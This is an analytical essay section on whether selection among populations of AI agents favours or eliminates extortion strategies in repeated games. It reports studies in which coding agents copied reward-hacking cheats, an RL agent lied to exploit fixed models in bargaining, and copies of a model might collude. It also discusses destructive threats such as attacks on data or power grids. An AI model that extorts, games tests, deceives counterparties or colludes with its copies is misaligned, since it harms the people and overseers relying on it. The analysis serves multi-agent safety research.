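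### What counts as population size

In the theory, N is the number of players who both meet and copy one another. A million simultaneous conversations on one model do not count as a million players if they all change together when the company updates the model. If users choose between models and instructions by comparing results, as in the 2026 simulations, N is the number of users. If change comes mainly from developers copying each other's successful products, N is the number of developers, which may be less than ten.

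Even a handful of developers need not be a small population in the sense that favours extortion. Extortion does well in small populations because players never meet themselves, but two copies of the same model can meet. Suppose that two developers each run half of all agents. One developer's agents extort with χ = 2 and the other's play WSLS, in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1:

| Who meets whom | Extortioners average | WSLS players average |
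|---|---|---|
| Only agents from different developers | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Any two agents | 0.42 | 1.21 |

The extortioners stay ahead only if more than 83% of matches are between agents from different developers. Simulations by Hilbe and colleagues support this, because extortion lost its advantage even in very small populations when players could meet themselves.

Agents can also copy each other without a user or developer changing anything. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents a problem with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

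When agents copy each other in this way, N depends on who can see whose work. This copying also resembles imitation under weak selection, since many agents copied cheats that the system had rejected. However, Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of the 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid's experiments did not involve extortion, so they show only that behaviour can spread by copying.

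### Copies that recognise each other

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) write in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that agents in the same interaction often already run on the same family of models. This puts extortion at a disadvantage unless the copies recognise each other and don't extort each other, as tagged extortioners do.

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after seeing a score for how similar their opponent was to them. Without a score, all the models except GPT-4o almost always defected. As the score rose from 0% to 100%, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and went back to defecting at higher scores.

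A player might cooperate with a similar opponent for selfish reasons, if it expects the opponent to reach the same decision. Kundu and colleagues make this precise. Let q be the chance that the opponent would change its move in the same way. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a player who abandons mutual cooperation then expects 3(1 − q) instead of 2. Cooperation is therefore stable if

$$2 \ge 3(1-q), \quad \text{that is, if} \quad q \ge \tfrac{1}{3}$$

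Even imperfect recognition could help extortioners. With χ = 2, an unconditional cooperator earns 8/7 against an extortioner. Suppose extortioners earned 2 from each other whenever they recognised one another and 0 otherwise. To do better than cooperators at every mixture of the two, they would need to recognise one another in more than 4/7 (about 57%) of their matches with each other.

Recognition in these experiments was too loose to help an extortioner much. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and models that judged similarity on their own tended to rate other models as very similar to themselves. An extortioner that cooperated so readily would run out of opponents to extort, and other agents could easily pass as copies of it.

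### Total payoff or a lead over rivals

Someone choosing an agent to negotiate a purchase usually wants a low price, whatever the seller earns. Selecting agents by their own payoff alone works against extortion when extortioners often meet one another. The results in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) suggest that choosing the highest scorer would not reliably favour extortion either. ZD strategies finished throughout the ranking, and generous ones did particularly well.

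Agents might instead be under pressure to beat their rivals, for example if buyers choose models by head-to-head wins or if a firm gains customers when a competitor does badly. GPT-4o's original aggressive strategies would benefit from this pressure because they finished ahead of cooperative opponents, even though they lowered their own payoff. A small reward for winning could be enough to favor them. By the formula for a bonus k, a bonus of 0.1 for each unit of lead makes selection in a very large population work as it would in a population of 12.

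The evolutionary studies of language models all selected agents by their payoffs, sometimes relative to the population average, and none gave a bonus for outscoring an opponent. The researchers chose these rules in advance, so the results cannot show how people and companies choose between agents.

### Fixed models and adapting partners

A model's weights usually stay the same between releases, while users can rewrite their instructions in minutes and other agents can adapt during a conversation. This looks like the case of slowly evolving hosts and fast-evolving symbionts, which favoured extortion. The comparison holds only if the model keeps to a rule that rewards cooperation and its partners learn to cooperate with that particular model.

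A language model with fixed weights does not necessarily follow a fixed rule. The same version of Gemini cooperated on 85% of its moves in one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments with long matches, but on only 2% in the one with very short matches. An extortioner's partners may not give in either, since the reasoning models that Jung and colleagues tested mostly stopped cooperating with extortioners. Whether language models adapt faster than people is also unclear. Singh and colleagues report that models recovered faster than their ten human subjects after an opponent changed strategy, but they conclude the opposite in their introduction.

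A fixed model can also become the victim. In one of the bargaining games used by Piche and colleagues, rock-paper-scissors hands determined which player had the more valuable role. An agent trained by reinforcement learning lied about which hand beat which, and both GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the lie and the unequal split that followed. Neither model's weights changed in response, so the trained agent could learn to exploit them.

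The comparison with hosts fits best where agents have separate roles. A large retailer might use one agent to negotiate with thousands of customers, whose own agents learn which offers it accepts. The retailer's agent would never negotiate with a copy of itself. Customers who can buy elsewhere would limit what it could demand, as symbionts that can leave limit their host.

### Repeated encounters and stable identities

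Extortion works only if the same partners meet again and recognise each other. In the donation game, a player can enforce χ = 2 only if the chance of another round is at least 5/7, or about 71%. Suppose a relationship continues with probability 0.9, but the agents recognise a returning partner only three times in four. If failing to recognise a partner amounts to starting a new match, the effective chance of another round is 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68%. That is too low for extortion with χ = 2, but high enough for steeper extortion with χ above about 2.3.

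Agents that can easily change their names are therefore harder to extort, but also harder to reward for cooperating. If the effective chance falls below one third, neither extortion nor tit for tat can give a partner a reason to cooperate. A platform that introduces stable identities to encourage cooperation also makes extortion possible. It can offset this by giving agents a record of how others have behaved and letting them choose their partners, so that an extortioner loses partners as well as cooperation.

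### Open markets and unequal relationships

The argument that selection will weed out extortion is strongest for an open market where agents of many kinds trade with each other, copies of the same model often meet, and users switch to whatever pays them best. Aggressive strategies were also at a disadvantage from an equal start even in populations of only 12 players, which is somewhat encouraging. But this result concerns aggression in general rather than extortion in particular, and the simulations with 512 users show that selection can eliminate most cooperation without any extortion.

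The opposing argument is that populations of AI agents may be effectively small and unequal, however many agents are running. A few developers could supply most of the models, and their agents could deal mainly with people or weaker agents on the other side of a market. Inequality seems the more serious concern. Extortioners lose the advantage of a small population if they meet their own copies, but they don't have this problem when their partners belong to a separate population. None of the evolutionary studies of language models tested separate populations that adapted at different speeds.

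*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways in which groups of AI systems can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two of its seven risk factors are selection pressures, and commitment and trust. Two extortioners end up in conflict if they do not recognise each other, but could collude against everyone else if they do.

Willis and colleagues conclude from their 2026 simulations that large groups tend to have bad outcomes when users imitate successful users, unless institutions support cooperation. They suggest reputation systems, communication channels and limits on what agents can do. For extortion, it is important that these measures let several victims act together, because a victim who refuses alone gets a lower payoff while others share the benefit.

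### Threats outside the model

An extortioner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cannot leave its partner worse off than mutual defection would. An agent that threatened to destroy a company's data or shut down a power grid could do its target far more harm. Suppose that a target that refused a demand would lose 100 instead of ending up with zero. If it believed the threat, it would be better off accepting any loss smaller than 100. The extortioner would no longer have to let its target gain something by cooperating.

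Many serious threats also happen only once, so the target cannot test the terms through repeated play and must decide in advance whether to believe the threat. If the target refuses, carrying out the threat may not benefit the threatener, so the threat's credibility depends on prior commitment or a reputation with others. The results on memory-one strategies do not cover commitment or reputation.

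Selection may also act too late to prevent serious harm. Suppose that players who make destructive threats have a disadvantage of 10% per generation, but 0.1% of the population adopts the strategy each generation. Their share then settles at about 0.001/0.1, or 1%. If each of them inflicts a loss once per generation equal to the gains from 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation, the average player loses ten rounds' worth per generation. If the harm were 100 times greater, the average loss would be too, but the threateners' disadvantage would not necessarily grow, because their victims bear the loss. In a small population, greater harm can even help the threateners by setting their rivals further back. If the harm destroys the population, selection has no later generation in which to act against the strategy.

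Willis and colleagues had models write complete strategies as programs, partly so that developers could inspect them and reject dangerous ones before deployment. This is much harder with a model that chooses each move as it plays, because nobody can read its whole strategy in advance.
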